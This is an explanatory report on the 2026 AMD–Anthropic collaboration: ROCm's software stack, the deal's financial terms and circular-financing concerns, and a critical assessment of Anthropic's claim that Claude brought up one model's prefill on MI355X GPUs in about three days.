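# The use of Claude to speed up AMD's software development under the 2026 AMD–Anthropic collaboration

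## What is AMD's GPU software, and why did it need to improve?

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is an American company that designs processors, including the Instinct line of graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres. GPUs are the usual chips for running AI models because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells most data-centre GPUs.

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Claude can answer questions in a chat window and, with the right tools, work as a coding agent that reads and edits files, runs programs, checks the results and tries again over many steps. In July 2026, AMD and Anthropic announced that Claude would do this kind of work on AMD's GPU software.

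AMD's GPU software is called ROCm. AMD's *What is ROCm?* (2026) describes it as a collection of compilers, libraries, debuggers and other tools for programming AMD GPUs, most of it open source. Developers wrote most AI code first for CUDA, Nvidia's counterpart to ROCm, so AMD has spent years making programs written for Nvidia GPUs run on its own.

### From a request down to the chip

When someone sends a question to a language model running on an AMD GPU, a serving engine, typically vLLM or SGLang, receives it. The engine splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and groups the request with those of other users so that the GPU can work on many at once.

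A model is a long series of mathematical operations, most of them multiplications of large tables of numbers, called matrices. Its developers usually write these operations in PyTorch, a programming framework whose lead maintainer is Meta. A line of PyTorch code specifies which two matrices to multiply, but not how a particular chip should do it. PyTorch or the serving engine handles that by calling a library of kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU and each perform one of the model's operations, such as a matrix multiplication.

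AMD's main kernel library for language models is AITER. According to AMD's *AITER* page, vLLM and SGLang use it by default on AMD hardware. Some of its kernels are written in Triton, a language where the programmer describes work on whole blocks of a table and leaves the finer details to the compiler. For the most heavily used operations, AMD's engineers write assembly code by hand. HIP, AMD's close imitation of the CUDA programming language, offers a level of control between these two. A compiler translates the source into instructions for a particular GPU design, and the driver loads the result onto the chip and starts it.

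| Layer | What it does | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | Runs a model for many users | vLLM, SGLang, ATOM | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM |
| Framework | Expresses the model as operations | PyTorch on ROCm | PyTorch on CUDA |
| Kernel libraries | Supply ready-made kernels | AITER, hipBLASLt, Composable Kernel | cuDNN, cuBLASLt, CUTLASS |
| Communication library | Moves data between GPUs | RCCL | NCCL |
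| Kernel languages | Let engineers write new kernels | HIP, Triton | CUDA C++, Triton |
| Compiler | Produces instructions for one GPU design | HIP-Clang | NVCC |
| Driver and runtime | Load and start kernels | ROCm | CUDA |

A mistake in one layer can waste the speed of all the others. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), which reports tests of AMD's MI300X for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an example. PyTorch has two commands for multiplying matrices that should be equally fast, but on the MI300X the one most people use was much slower. AMD had two matrix libraries, and the popular command still called the one that lacked good kernels for this chip. As a result, most users went without the fast kernel for a couple of months in the summer of 2024.

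### Prefill and decode

A language model answers in two stages that strain the chip in different ways. During prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, often thousands of tokens. It stores intermediate results for each token in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and reads the entire cache for each new token.

vLLM's *Beyond Porting*, a post of February 2026 by AMD and the company Embedded LLM, spells out the consequence. The limit on prefill is how fast the chip can calculate, whereas decode depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory. An engineer who tunes a kernel for prefill therefore picks large blocks of work that keep the arithmetic units busy, and one who tunes for decode arranges the data so that the chip reads as little of it as possible. A busy server has both kinds of request in nearly every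 batch. AMD's answer in vLLM is to sort the requests and send each kind to its own kernel, with a third route for long prompts that the engine processes in pieces.

In the same post's benchmarks, AITER's kernels delivered roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times the output of the generic Triton ones on DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, with prompts of 10,000 tokens. Most of the gain came from a decode kernel written by hand in assembly. The post's headline figure of up to 4.4 times comes from a comparison with an older AMD option on another model, Qwen3-235B. The older option's fast decode kernel did not support that model's dimensions, so vLLM fell back on slow general-purpose code. On the same model, the gain over the ordinary Triton option was 8 to 36 percent. The 4.4 figure therefore mainly reflects the slowdown from a missing kernel. Such a slowdown doesn't cause a crash, so a user who doesn't know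 what speed to expect may never notice it.

### Why a fast kernel does not travel

AMD's HIPIFY tools help move code from CUDA to HIP by renaming commands, so that *cudaMalloc*, which reserves memory, becomes *hipMalloc*. AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* gives the example of a 512-line program with 15 CUDA references, which the tool converts without a warning. But the tools neither run the program nor check that its results are right, according to the training slides in ENCCS's *Porting Applications to HIP*. They also don't change any assumptions the original programmer made about the chip.

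One such assumption is the size of a thread group. A GPU runs its threads (parallel copies of the same small program) in groups that move in step. AMD's *kernel language* reference gives the group size as 32 on Nvidia's chips and 64 on the AMD family that includes the MI300X and MI355X. Suppose a kernel has to add up 64 numbers, one per thread. On an Nvidia chip, the threads form two groups. Each thread adds the number held 16 places further along in its group, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. After these five steps, the first thread of each group has the total of its 32 numbers, and the kernel adds the two totals. On an MI355X, all 64 threads form a single group, so the same five steps give its first thread the total of only the first 32 numbers. A kernel that reads one total per group then returns a wrong sum without an error message. A sixth step that adds the number 32 places along would fix this.

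Other code with the number 32 built in gives correct results but runs slowly. The issue note *Different warp size in AMD/ROCM*, edited by Tomas Oberhuber, quotes AMD's warning that such code will use only half of the machine. The training slides advise programmers to search their files for "32" "just in case". *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that the MI455X, AMD's newest design, goes back to groups of 32. Kernels written around AMD's groups of 64 therefore also need to be rechecked.

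On-chip memory raises a similar problem. Each processing unit in a GPU has a small, very fast memory for the blocks of data it is working on, and engineers choose block sizes to fill it. The MI455X has 320 kilobytes per unit, more than Nvidia's comparable chips. A kernel sized to fill that memory will not fit on a chip with less, and one sized for a smaller memory leaves part of the MI455X's unused. The balance between calculating and fetching data also changes. AMD's *Posts in Software tools & optimizations* explains that the MI455X does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as the MI355X but reads memory only about three times as fast. A kernel that balanced the two on the MI355X therefore spends time waiting for data on the MI455X.

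Number formats are another difficulty. To save memory, engineers store a model's numbers in eight bits or even four. AMD's *FP8 Numbers* page warns that the MI300 generation uses a different 8-bit format from other GPUs. The same eight bits stand for a number half as large on an MI300X as in the common format, so a model loaded without conversion would produce nonsense. vLLM needed a change to handle this, and the contributor who wrote it, gshtras, in *[AMD][FP8] Using MI300 FP8 format on ROCm for block_quant*, called it essential for running DeepSeek V3. The MI355X supports only one 4-bit format, in which 32 numbers share a scaling factor. Nvidia's 4-bit format has a factor for every 16 numbers, which is more accurate, and the MI455X can read it directly.

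Other GPU vendors face the same problems. Ringlein and van Lunteren (2026), of IBM Research, found that the Triton version of a simple vLLM kernel, which writes to the KV cache, ran 16 percent faster than the CUDA version because the CUDA code divided the work into blocks that did not suit the GPU they used. They conclude that low-level code loses speed whenever the hardware changes, even between GPUs from the same vendor. Their evidence is limited to one kernel, and they build Triton kernels for vLLM themselves, but AMD's account of the MI455X supports the same conclusion. Nvidia has an easier time mainly because so many people rewrite kernels for each new Nvidia chip.

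*Bring-up* is the engineering term for getting a model to run correctly, and then fast, on hardware new to it. Much of it is a loop in which engineers start the model, read the error, find the cause in somebody else's code, fix it and start again. Shan and colleagues, who test new models on many GPUs for SemiAnalysis, now use coding agents for a good part of this work. An agent fetches the published settings for a model, starts the benchmark and monitors it. When the serving engine fails, the agent looks for the cause, then either tries a fix or asks a person.

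### How AMD fell behind

By July 2026 SemiAnalysis no longer called ROCm broken, but the reputation AMD was trying to shed dates from the MI300X, a chip it launched in late 2023. The MI300X had better specifications than Nvidia's H100, with 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second against 989 trillion, and 192 gigabytes of memory against 80. Patel and colleagues tested the MI300X over five months in 2024 and found that it reached about 620 trillion operations a second in matrix multiplication, or 47 percent of its rating. The H100 reached about 720 trillion, or 73 percent.

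Even the 620 depended on a special software package that an AMD engineer had prepared for the testers. It had about 60 commands and took around five hours to build, while Nvidia's needed one line. For a couple of months that summer, AMD's standard kernel for attention (the operation a model uses to relate each token to the others) had been so slow in training that an ordinary processor would have done part of the work faster. AMD had fixed another attention bug internally in May, but the fix did not reach a public version of PyTorch until October. AMD said it ran more than 200,000 tests every night. The testers doubted that these were the right tests and advised AMD to put thousands of GPUs into PyTorch's continuous integration (CI), the automated tests that run on each proposed code change.

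The MI300X's main problem seems to have been its software. Just before publication, AMD supplied an unfinished development version, and with it the same MI300X overtook the H100 and the newer H200 in training tests on two Llama models. The connections between GPUs were a real hardware weakness, though, since two MI300Xs could exchange 64 gigabytes a second and two H100s could exchange 450. The study also dealt with training, while the work on ROCm that matters most for running Claude is on inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers.

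AMD's most damaging customer loss was Microsoft, which bought the MI300X but skipped the next two generations, the MI325X and the MI355X. Shan and colleagues blame both poor software and unreliable memory chips from Samsung. They date the break to 2023, but SemiAnalysis had earlier dated Microsoft's disappointment to early 2024, which fits better with the MI300X's release at the end of 2023. This account is SemiAnalysis's reading of the market, not an explanation from Microsoft.

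AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, contacted SemiAnalysis within hours of the December 2024 article. The following spring, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) reported in *AMD 2.0* that AMD had made rapid progress over four months. It had supplied MI300X GPUs for PyTorch's CI, which had none before the article, and had begun to answer outside developers in public. SemiAnalysis gives its own article much of the credit, which is hard to check, though the timing fits. But AMD still passed only 77 percent of one group of PyTorch tests, while Nvidia passed over 90 percent. AMD also paid its AI software engineers considerably less than Nvidia did, and had less than a twentieth as many GPUs for them to work with. New kernels still tended to appear for CUDA first, and an optimised ROCm version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, had taken several quarters.

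Shan and colleagues later summed up the 2024 article's verdict as a "0% chance" of catching up with Nvidia, though the article had given AMD a chance in training if it invested more in software and testing. In May 2025, Chen, Patel and colleagues finished six months of inference comparisons for *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* and found that the results differed from task to task. In January 2026, AMD announced in *ROCm Becomes a First-Class Platform in the vLLM Ecosystem* that its GPUs would now "just work" with vLLM. SemiAnalysis praised the underlying change, which made stable ROCm support part of vLLM's regular releases.

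## What did AMD and Anthropic agree to in July 2026?

On 22 July 2026, AMD and Anthropic announced a large purchase of GPUs, an investment and a collaboration on software. In the press release, AMD describes the software work in one three-sentence paragraph. AMD also quotes its own Lisa Su and Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, but neither mentions that Claude will work on AMD's software.

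### The three software commitments

AMD and Anthropic agreed to a "multiyear engineering collaboration" that uses Claude to speed up AMD's software development. "The teams" are to optimise workloads for Instinct GPUs and accelerate the development of ROCm. AMD will also adopt Claude across its own engineering and product development teams.

A workload is a job the chip runs, such as training a model or using it to answer users' questions. "The teams" presumably means engineers from both companies using Claude. The release doesn't specify whose workloads they will optimise, but Brown describes Anthropic as optimising its AMD capacity "for training and serving Claude", so its own probably come first. Anthropic would then have the most to gain. If the engineers get 20 percent more output from each GPU, Anthropic can serve the same number of users with about a sixth fewer GPUs. AMD gets a satisfied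 buyer, but its other customers benefit only if the improvements end up in shared code, since a kernel that fits the exact dimensions of one Claude model would be of little use to them.

Faster ROCm development would help far more people, because most of ROCm is open source and a better compiler or kernel library reaches everyone who has an AMD GPU. That includes Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Meta, which each plan to install up to three times as many gigawatts of AMD GPUs as Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers may therefore spend part of their time making rival models cheaper to run. Anthropic has good reason to accept this, because it will run ROCm on its own racks and won't have to maintain a fix alone once AMD adds it to ROCm.

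The broad adoption of Claude applies only to AMD's staff. AMD gets whatever time the tool saves, and Anthropic gets a large corporate customer, although the release mentions no contract or price. This commitment is the widest of the three, because AMD's engineers also design processors and networking equipment. It is also the least connected with ROCm, so heavy use of Claude inside AMD would not by itself show that ROCm is improving faster.

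AMD has since repeated these commitments without making them much more specific. It wrote in *AAI 2026* (2026), a release from its product event on 23 July, that the partners had "further outlined" their plans, but the three sentences on software are almost identical to those of the day before. On the earnings call of 4 August, transcribed in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Su spoke of a "joint engineering collaboration". "Joint" was the only new word, and it supports the reading that engineers from both companies take part. AMD also warns investors that the collaboration may turn out differently than described, by listing it among the forward-looking statements in the legal notice under the July announcement.

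### The purchase and the investment

Anthropic agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 Series GPUs, with deployment of the first gigawatt beginning in the first half of 2027. The gigawatts measure the electricity the hardware draws, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The GPUs are MI455Xs in Helios racks, each of which combines 72 GPUs with 18 AMD CPUs and AMD's networking. AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future". The release doesn't include a price for the hardware.

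The announcement also officially confirmed for the first time that Anthropic already ran Claude on AMD's MI355X, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. Three days earlier, SemiAnalysis had reported finding Anthropic's name in a file that an AMD senior director kept in a public code repository. The file gave Anthropic the highest priority score for a customer, the same as Meta's.

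AMD's earlier deals with OpenAI and Meta instead gave each customer a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price. Each warrant covers up to 160 million shares, nearly 10 percent of AMD's existing shares, at one cent apiece. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to the US securities regulator, sets out the conditions. The customer earns the shares in stages by buying set amounts of Instinct GPUs, and AMD's share price must also reach certain levels. Neither company had earned any shares by 27 June.

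A full warrant would be worth around $32 billion at about $200 a share, the price AMD paid to buy back some of its own stock in early 2026. The holder would pay $1.6 million for the shares. In effect, OpenAI gets a discount on its GPUs, which AMD's existing shareholders fund by owning a smaller part of the company. Under Anthropic's deal as announced, AMD pays cash for shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic receives no AMD stock.

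A note in AMD's quarterly report says that after 27 June the company committed to invest up to $5.0 billion, "subject to certain contingencies", and expects to make the investments through its 2028 financial year, which ends that December. The note doesn't name the recipient, but the amount and date match the Anthropic deal. *Anthropic as AI Infrastructure Race Accelerates*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reports that the money is expected to follow deployment milestones, which would mean AMD pays in stages as Anthropic installs the GPUs. That would fit the contingencies in the note, but AMD's own announcement mentions no milestones.

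Some of the hardware has arrived early. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, on the 3 November earnings call, Su named Anthropic among the customers that had already brought their first Helios racks online. A few racks draw far less than a gigawatt. A questioner on the same call put AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts. If Anthropic's first gigawatt is all deployed that year, it would be about a third of the total.

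### What the companies did not disclose

Neither July release sets a target for the software work. Without one, it is hard to check whether the collaboration does "accelerate" that work, because this requires estimating how fast ROCm would have improved anyway. SemiAnalysis's tests showed that ROCm was already improving before July.

The agreement has no stated budget or number of engineers either. AMD spent $2.5 billion on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and attributes the rise mainly to a larger workforce. That quarter ended before the deal, so the figure is a baseline for later comparisons. But if ROCm improves faster from now on, the new staff could be the reason as easily as Claude.

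The companies didn't specify which versions of Claude they would use, or whether AMD's engineers would get models that Anthropic has not released to the public. The agreement runs for several years, and "Claude" will refer to models of quite different ability over that time, so a result from 2026 may be a poor guide to what the collaboration can do in 2028.

It is also unclear who will own the resulting code. Whatever AMD adds to the open-source parts of ROCm becomes available to everyone under the existing licences. The announcement contains no such assurance about kernels for Anthropic's own models, and either company might want to keep those kernels private. Much of the work could therefore never become public.

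AMD doesn't appear to have promised Anthropic exclusivity. The day after the announcement, AMD introduced ROCm.ai, a set of tools for AI-assisted GPU programming, and advertised its support for Claude, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor. In the same release, AMD said OpenAI was working with it to optimise GPT models on the MI455X, using Triton and ROCm, and Meta was helping to adapt AMD's software to Meta's own workloads. Because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all improving software for the same GPU, it will be harder to credit any one company or its model with the result. Nothing in the announcement prevents Anthropic from doing similar work for Nvidia.

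Access to confidential designs matters because AMD releases new GPUs so often, with the MI500 Series planned for 2027 and the MI600 Series for 2028. Engineers have to start from unpublished AMD documents to have fast kernels ready the day a chip ships. The announcement doesn't cover whether Anthropic's staff, or Claude itself, may see such documents. AMD has reason to be careful about sharing them, since Anthropic also uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Anthropic also has secrets to protect, because AMD's engineers can hardly tune a Claude model without learning something about how it is built.

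Neither company promised to publish results. For evidence, outsiders have the companies' own statements, the public parts of ROCm's code and independent benchmarks.

### Supplier, customer and shareholder

AMD sells GPUs to Anthropic, uses Anthropic's model and is set to own part of Anthropic. It stands to gain in each role from favorable accounts of Claude and ROCm.

As a supplier, AMD needs buyers to trust its software. The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts* suggests that the engineering collaboration may matter more than the hardware, because AMD would be using its customer's AI to fix its software, its oldest weakness. If other customers come to expect that improvement, AMD can sell more Helios racks before the software is finished. AMD also has investors to persuade. Sharma (2026), in *AMD postQ*, found that analysts raised their forecasts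 for AMD after its second-quarter results, while expectations of heavier investment put downward pressure on the share price. AMD can defend that spending more easily if its software appears to be catching up.

As a shareholder, AMD would profit from Anthropic's success in general. It has already made gains on other companies this way. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD reported $598 million of other income, nearly a quarter of its profit before tax. Most of it came from paper gains on AMD's investments in companies that had just gone public. Anthropic is preparing to go public too. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, seven weeks before the AMD announcement, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the public version followed in late October.

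AMD is useful to Anthropic as an example for other customers. GPU programming is difficult, and a chip company that trusts Claude with it may persuade other engineering firms to use Claude too. Good AMD software would also strengthen Anthropic's position with its other suppliers, because Anthropic could move models between chips more easily and depend less on any one supplier. It has arrangements for 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips and 3.5 gigawatts of Google's.

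Anthropic also has a practical interest beyond publicity, because it has to run Claude on these GPUs and slow or faulty software would cost it money every day. The engineers will therefore probably do serious work. But neither company would gain much from publishing a disappointing result, so outside measurements deserve more weight than either company's account of its own success.

### Circular financing

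Critics of the AI industry's finances object to deals in which a supplier invests in its own customer, because the customer can spend the money on the supplier's products. The supplier then records sales that look like evidence of demand, even though it provided part of the money. The Next Web compares AMD's investment to Nvidia's investments in companies that buy its chips, such as $2 billion in the cloud company Nebius, and says both chipmakers invest to lock in demand for their hardware.

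Such ties can also spread losses. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, points out that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors as well as its largest commercial partners. If either pulled back, Anthropic would lose revenue and an important shareholder's support at the same time.

AMD has several such ties. Meta holds a warrant to buy AMD shares, and in October 2026 AMD invested $1 billion in Meta shares, as Wheatley reports. AMD also guarantees some business partners' data-centre leases, and could owe up to $4.1 billion if they defaulted.

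The companies respond that the demand is real. Brown described the July deal as a way of "meeting demand from our customers". On the November call, an analyst asked Su whether AMD's customers would have the financing and land for everything they planned to install in 2027. She replied that AMD was planning the expansion with its customers and knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. She addressed land and power, but not financing, in the answer Kovar quotes.

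The numbers support the companies' case fairly well for this deal. Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and investors valued it at $965 billion in its latest funding round, according to AllMind. At that valuation, $5 billion buys about 0.5 percent of the company. That $5 billion is also less than 3 percent of the $180 billion or more that Anthropic has announced in computing commitments. AMD's money can't be the main reason Anthropic is able to buy GPUs.

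The criticism applies better to Anthropic's funding as a whole. PitchBook calculates that Anthropic has used $126.8 billion of capital and has not yet produced cumulative free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment. Anthropic still relies on investors to pay for its growth, and some of them, including Amazon and Google, also sell it computing power.

AMD is taking the larger risk relative to its size. The full $5 billion investment would be 38 percent of the cash and short-term investments AMD held at the end of June. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, AMD could simultaneously lose a buyer for up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs, much of the value of its stake, and Anthropic's help with ROCm.

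## How did Claude get Anthropic's models running on AMD GPUs?

Anthropic had tried Claude on AMD's software before it signed the July agreement. One of its engineers gave Claude access to a rack of MI355X GPUs and told it to get an Anthropic model running there. Tom Brown has described the job twice, at AMD's product event on 23 July 2026 and in a presentation for investors that November. In November he claimed less for Claude but was more precise, saying that it got one stage of inference working for one model in about three days.

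### The keynote account

In the transcript of AMD's July keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Lisa Su asks Brown why Anthropic chose to buy from AMD now. Brown praises Helios, then says that bringing up a new hardware platform normally takes a huge effort. While considering the purchase, Anthropic started its own evaluation of the MI355X, and AMD supplied a rack. Anthropic expected a long process, but one engineer connected the machine to Claude, asked it to bring the machine up and left it working over the weekend. The result was a graph showing the performance of Anthropic's "leading model" on the AMD hardware going "up and up and up".

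Su replied that she had asked her team whether AMD was helping this engineer, and was told that Anthropic's people "say they don't need any help". Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined an offer of engineering help. This goes slightly further than what Su said, though AMD probably did offer. Anthropic may have had reasons to refuse besides confidence in Claude, such as keeping the design of its leading model private before the two companies had an agreement.

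Two days after the keynote, Shan and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that Brown himself had used Claude over the weekend, with the command "/goal", to bring up Anthropic's internal inference software. Naming Brown conflicts with the transcript, in which he spoke of "one engineer" and referred to that person as "they". Su also spoke of an engineer. The transcript doesn't mention the command, which SemiAnalysis may have heard about elsewhere. The command would fit the story, since its name suggests a way to give an agent an aim and let it work without further instructions.

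李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, went further than Brown had. It reported that Claude had completed the entire adaptation and performance tuning for the MI355X and ROCm in one weekend. Brown didn't specify which parts of inference worked or give a figure for speed. A rising graph doesn't show that tuning is complete either. If anything, it suggests that Claude was still finding things to improve.

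### The investor presentation

Anthropic gave the more exact account in the video and slides it prepared for investors before its stock market listing. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) quotes Brown as saying in the video that Anthropic had begun working with AMD GPUs that year and had used its Mythos model for the transition, which took three days "with basically no human intervention". Mythos wrote or ported nearly all the kernels.

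Anthropic launched the model, whose full name is Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 for a restricted group of users, with priority for defensive cybersecurity. Most companies therefore could not have used the same model to repeat the AMD experiment that spring. According to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic intended the model for cybersecurity, autonomous coding and agents that work for long periods.

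Two Chinese technology sites describe the slide in more detail. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the three days with 6 to 12 months by traditional methods, and put Claude's share of the kernels at close to 100 percent. A footnote limits the result to prompt processing for a single Anthropic model on the MI355X. Performance reached a "useful" level, which Anthropic did not define. Companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements to investors, which may be why this version has a footnote and the one on AMD's stage was less precise.

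| | Keynote, July 2026 | Investor presentation, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One rack of MI355X GPUs | MI355X GPUs |
| Time | A weekend | About three days |
| Model that did the work | Claude | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Model it got running | Anthropic's "leading model" | One Anthropic model |
| Stage of inference | Not specified | Prompt processing |
| Speed | Rising all weekend | A useful level |
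| People's part | One engineer set it going | Basically none |

The two accounts almost certainly describe the same episode, although Brown did not mention the keynote story in the quoted part of the presentation. Anthropic began its AMD work in 2026, and it could get Claude running on AMD for the first time only once. The chip is the same in both accounts, and a weekend that starts on Friday lasts about three days. Anthropic may have repeated the exercise later under better-controlled conditions and used that run for the slide, but Mythos Preview dates from the spring, which fits an evaluation before the July deal.

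It is less clear which model Claude got running. A set of notes on Anthropic's technical report, *Claude Mythos Preview*, calls Mythos Preview the company's most capable model at the time. If Brown's "leading model" meant Mythos Preview, then Mythos Preview wrote the software to run itself. But IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026) says it got another model to run, and 快科技 refers only to an internal model. The model's size matters because a small model that fits on one GPU is much easier to get running than one that engineers have to spread across many.

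### What worked after three days

Prefill processes the prompt and ends with the first token of the answer. A model needs decode to produce the rest at a reasonable speed.

Without decode, the GPU could still generate an answer by adding each new token to the prompt and reprocessing the whole sequence. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, it would process about 8.5 million tokens in total, compared with about 9,000 with a working decode stage. "Claude running on AMD" in Brown's sense therefore doesn't mean that anyone could have had a normal conversation with it on the MI355X after three days.

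Decode, the stage that the footnote leaves out, also takes up most of the time a user spends waiting for a long answer. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) gives timings for the language model MiniMax M3 on the MI355X after tuning, with 128 requests running at once. The median wait for the first token was 1.5 seconds. Each further token took 49 milliseconds on average, so the rest of a 1,000-token answer would take about 49 seconds. Claude models will have different timings, but decode will still take up most of the wait for their long answers.

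Prefill can be valuable by itself when an operator runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, as some do and as vLLM did for MiniMax M3. Anthropic could in principle process prompts on AMD GPUs and generate the answers on another company's chips, but it would have to move the KV cache quickly between machines that may store numbers in different formats. Brown didn't suggest in either account that Anthropic does this.

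#### How fast was it?

Anthropic has published neither the graph nor a number. To judge whether the speed was "useful", an outsider would need to know how many prompt tokens each GPU processed per second, and how that compared with the same model on an Nvidia GPU of similar price. A model can run correctly on a new chip and still be far slower than the hardware allows. The vLLM project reports that each MI355X at first produced 212 tokens a second with a 4-bit version of MiniMax M3. Later changes raised this to 944, or 4.4 times as much, partly because each copy of the model now ran on two GPUs instead of four. Those figures are for output tokens, so they can't be applied directly to prompt processing (prefill).

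#### What did Claude write?

"Wrote or ported" covers two tasks of different difficulty. To port a kernel, the agent starts with code that works on another chip and changes whatever does not suit the AMD design, such as the size of the thread groups. To write a new kernel, the agent also has to decide how to divide up the work. Anthropic did not disclose how many kernels were ported and how many were new.

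The share of almost 100 percent also depends on what Anthropic counted. If it counted kernels, one that copies a few numbers counts as much as the attention kernel, although the GPU may spend a thousand times longer on attention. A few kernels usually account for most of the running time, so people could have written only 2 percent of the kernels and still have been responsible for much of the speed. The percentage alone doesn't rule this out, but Brown's remark about human intervention makes it unlikely.

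#### What did people do?

The engineer connected Claude to the rack, gave it the instruction, and apparently did little else during the three days. Brown didn't mention whether the engineer checked on it over the weekend, and Brown's word "basically" allows for a few interventions. Claude worked in the usual loop of a coding agent.

Claude built on extensive earlier work by people at Anthropic and AMD. Anthropic already ran its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it had working code for the same operations and could obtain correct outputs for comparison. Its engineers had also split its software into parts that can move between chips. AMD had written the ROCm platform, and Brown credited its openness on stage, calling the weekend a testament to a platform that a human or an AI can build on. When a call to an AMD library fails, an agent can read the library's source code to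 find out why, whereas with a closed library it has only the error message and the manual.

So the engineer's short instruction relied on years of earlier work. A company whose software had only run on Nvidia GPUs should expect the job to take longer, even with the same model, because its code would contain more unnoticed assumptions.

#### What remained?

Decode is the largest part of the work that the result did not cover. 快科技 adds that it did not cover training or all performance tuning either. Before serving paying customers on the MI355X, Anthropic would also have had to make the software run reliably for weeks under uneven traffic, with prompts of every length and occasional GPU failures. It would have needed to check that answers were as good as on its other chips, since a slightly worse answer may be the only sign of a small numerical error.

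Anthropic seems to have done at least some of this by July, when AMD confirmed that Anthropic was already using the MI355X. That could mean anything from continued testing to serving customers at scale. Neither company has disclosed how long the remaining steps took or how much of that work Claude did. Claude's share would be more informative than the three days, because finishing and maintaining a system usually takes longer than getting it to run for the first time.

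### Twelve months against three days

Downing (2026), in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, writes that the time for the job was cut from "up to 12 months" to around three days, which is about 120 times faster. The slide's range started at six months, however, and compared with that the job was about 60 times faster.

"Up to" gives only the longest time such jobs took. The phrase would still be true if most took three months and only the worst took twelve. Compared with three months, the speedup would be about 30 times. The headline alone gives a maximum speedup of about 120 times and no minimum.

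The two times being compared also seem to cover different amounts of work. According to IT之家, adapting inference to a new platform usually takes 6 to 12 months. That work includes decode, while Claude's three days covered prefill for one model. If prefill makes up a quarter of the work, it would take three months of a twelve-month job, and Claude would again be 30 times faster. In a six-month job, prefill would take about six and a half weeks, and Claude would be about 15 times faster. The quarter is an assumption, since Anthropic did not publish a breakdown.

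The speedup for the whole job could be much smaller. If Claude did a quarter of a twelve-month job in three days and engineers did the rest at the old pace, the job would still take a little over nine months, a speedup of only 1.3 times. Anthropic would surely use Claude for the remaining work too, so the true speedup should be higher, but how much higher depends on how well Claude handles decode and the long work of making a system reliable.

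Claude may have saved even more labour than calendar time. 快科技 writes that connecting a new chip platform usually takes dozens of engineers several months. Two dozen engineers working for six months, for example, would put in twelve person-years. Anthropic did part of that work with Claude and one engineer, who left for the weekend. Anthropic did not say how many copies of Claude worked at once or how much computing they used, but running them for three days probably cost far less than several years of specialist salaries.

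The 6 to 12 months is an estimate, because nobody did this job on the MI355X without Claude. The estimate is fairly well informed, since Anthropic has moved its models to several other kinds of chip and knows how long that took. Even the lowest factor calculated for prefill, 15, would cut a job from a month and a half to three days. The evidence for a large gain on this stage is good, but the factor of 120 is best read as an upper limit.

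### An evaluation before the purchase

Neither account gives a date for the weekend. According to the notes on *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. AMD announced the deal on 22 July, so the weekend was probably in the five months between. It may have been in the first half of that period, since Shan and colleagues mention that SemiAnalysis's market forecasts already listed Anthropic as a future AMD customer about three months before the keynote.

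Claude did this work without AMD's engineers and before AMD and Anthropic had agreed to develop software together, so it is evidence of what Claude could do with the ROCm of early 2026, not a result of the agreement. Brown told the story when Su asked why Anthropic was buying now, which suggests that the easy bring-up helped persuade Anthropic to place the order. A customer that expects to spend a year adapting its software has to count that work against a cheaper chip, and after that weekend Anthropic had much less reason to do so.

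Brown mentioned no contribution to ROCm from the episode either, and Anthropic has not announced that it released the kernels.

Those kernels will be of limited use on the MI455X GPUs Anthropic has ordered. Shan and colleagues describe the MI455X's instruction set as completely different from the MI355X's, with separate kernels that AMD has to test separately. Anthropic therefore has to get its models running again for Helios. It can reuse the higher-level code and whatever it learned about directing Claude, but many of the kernels from that weekend will need rewriting. The figure in the November presentation's claim covers only the MI355X.

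## How does an AI agent write and tune GPU code?

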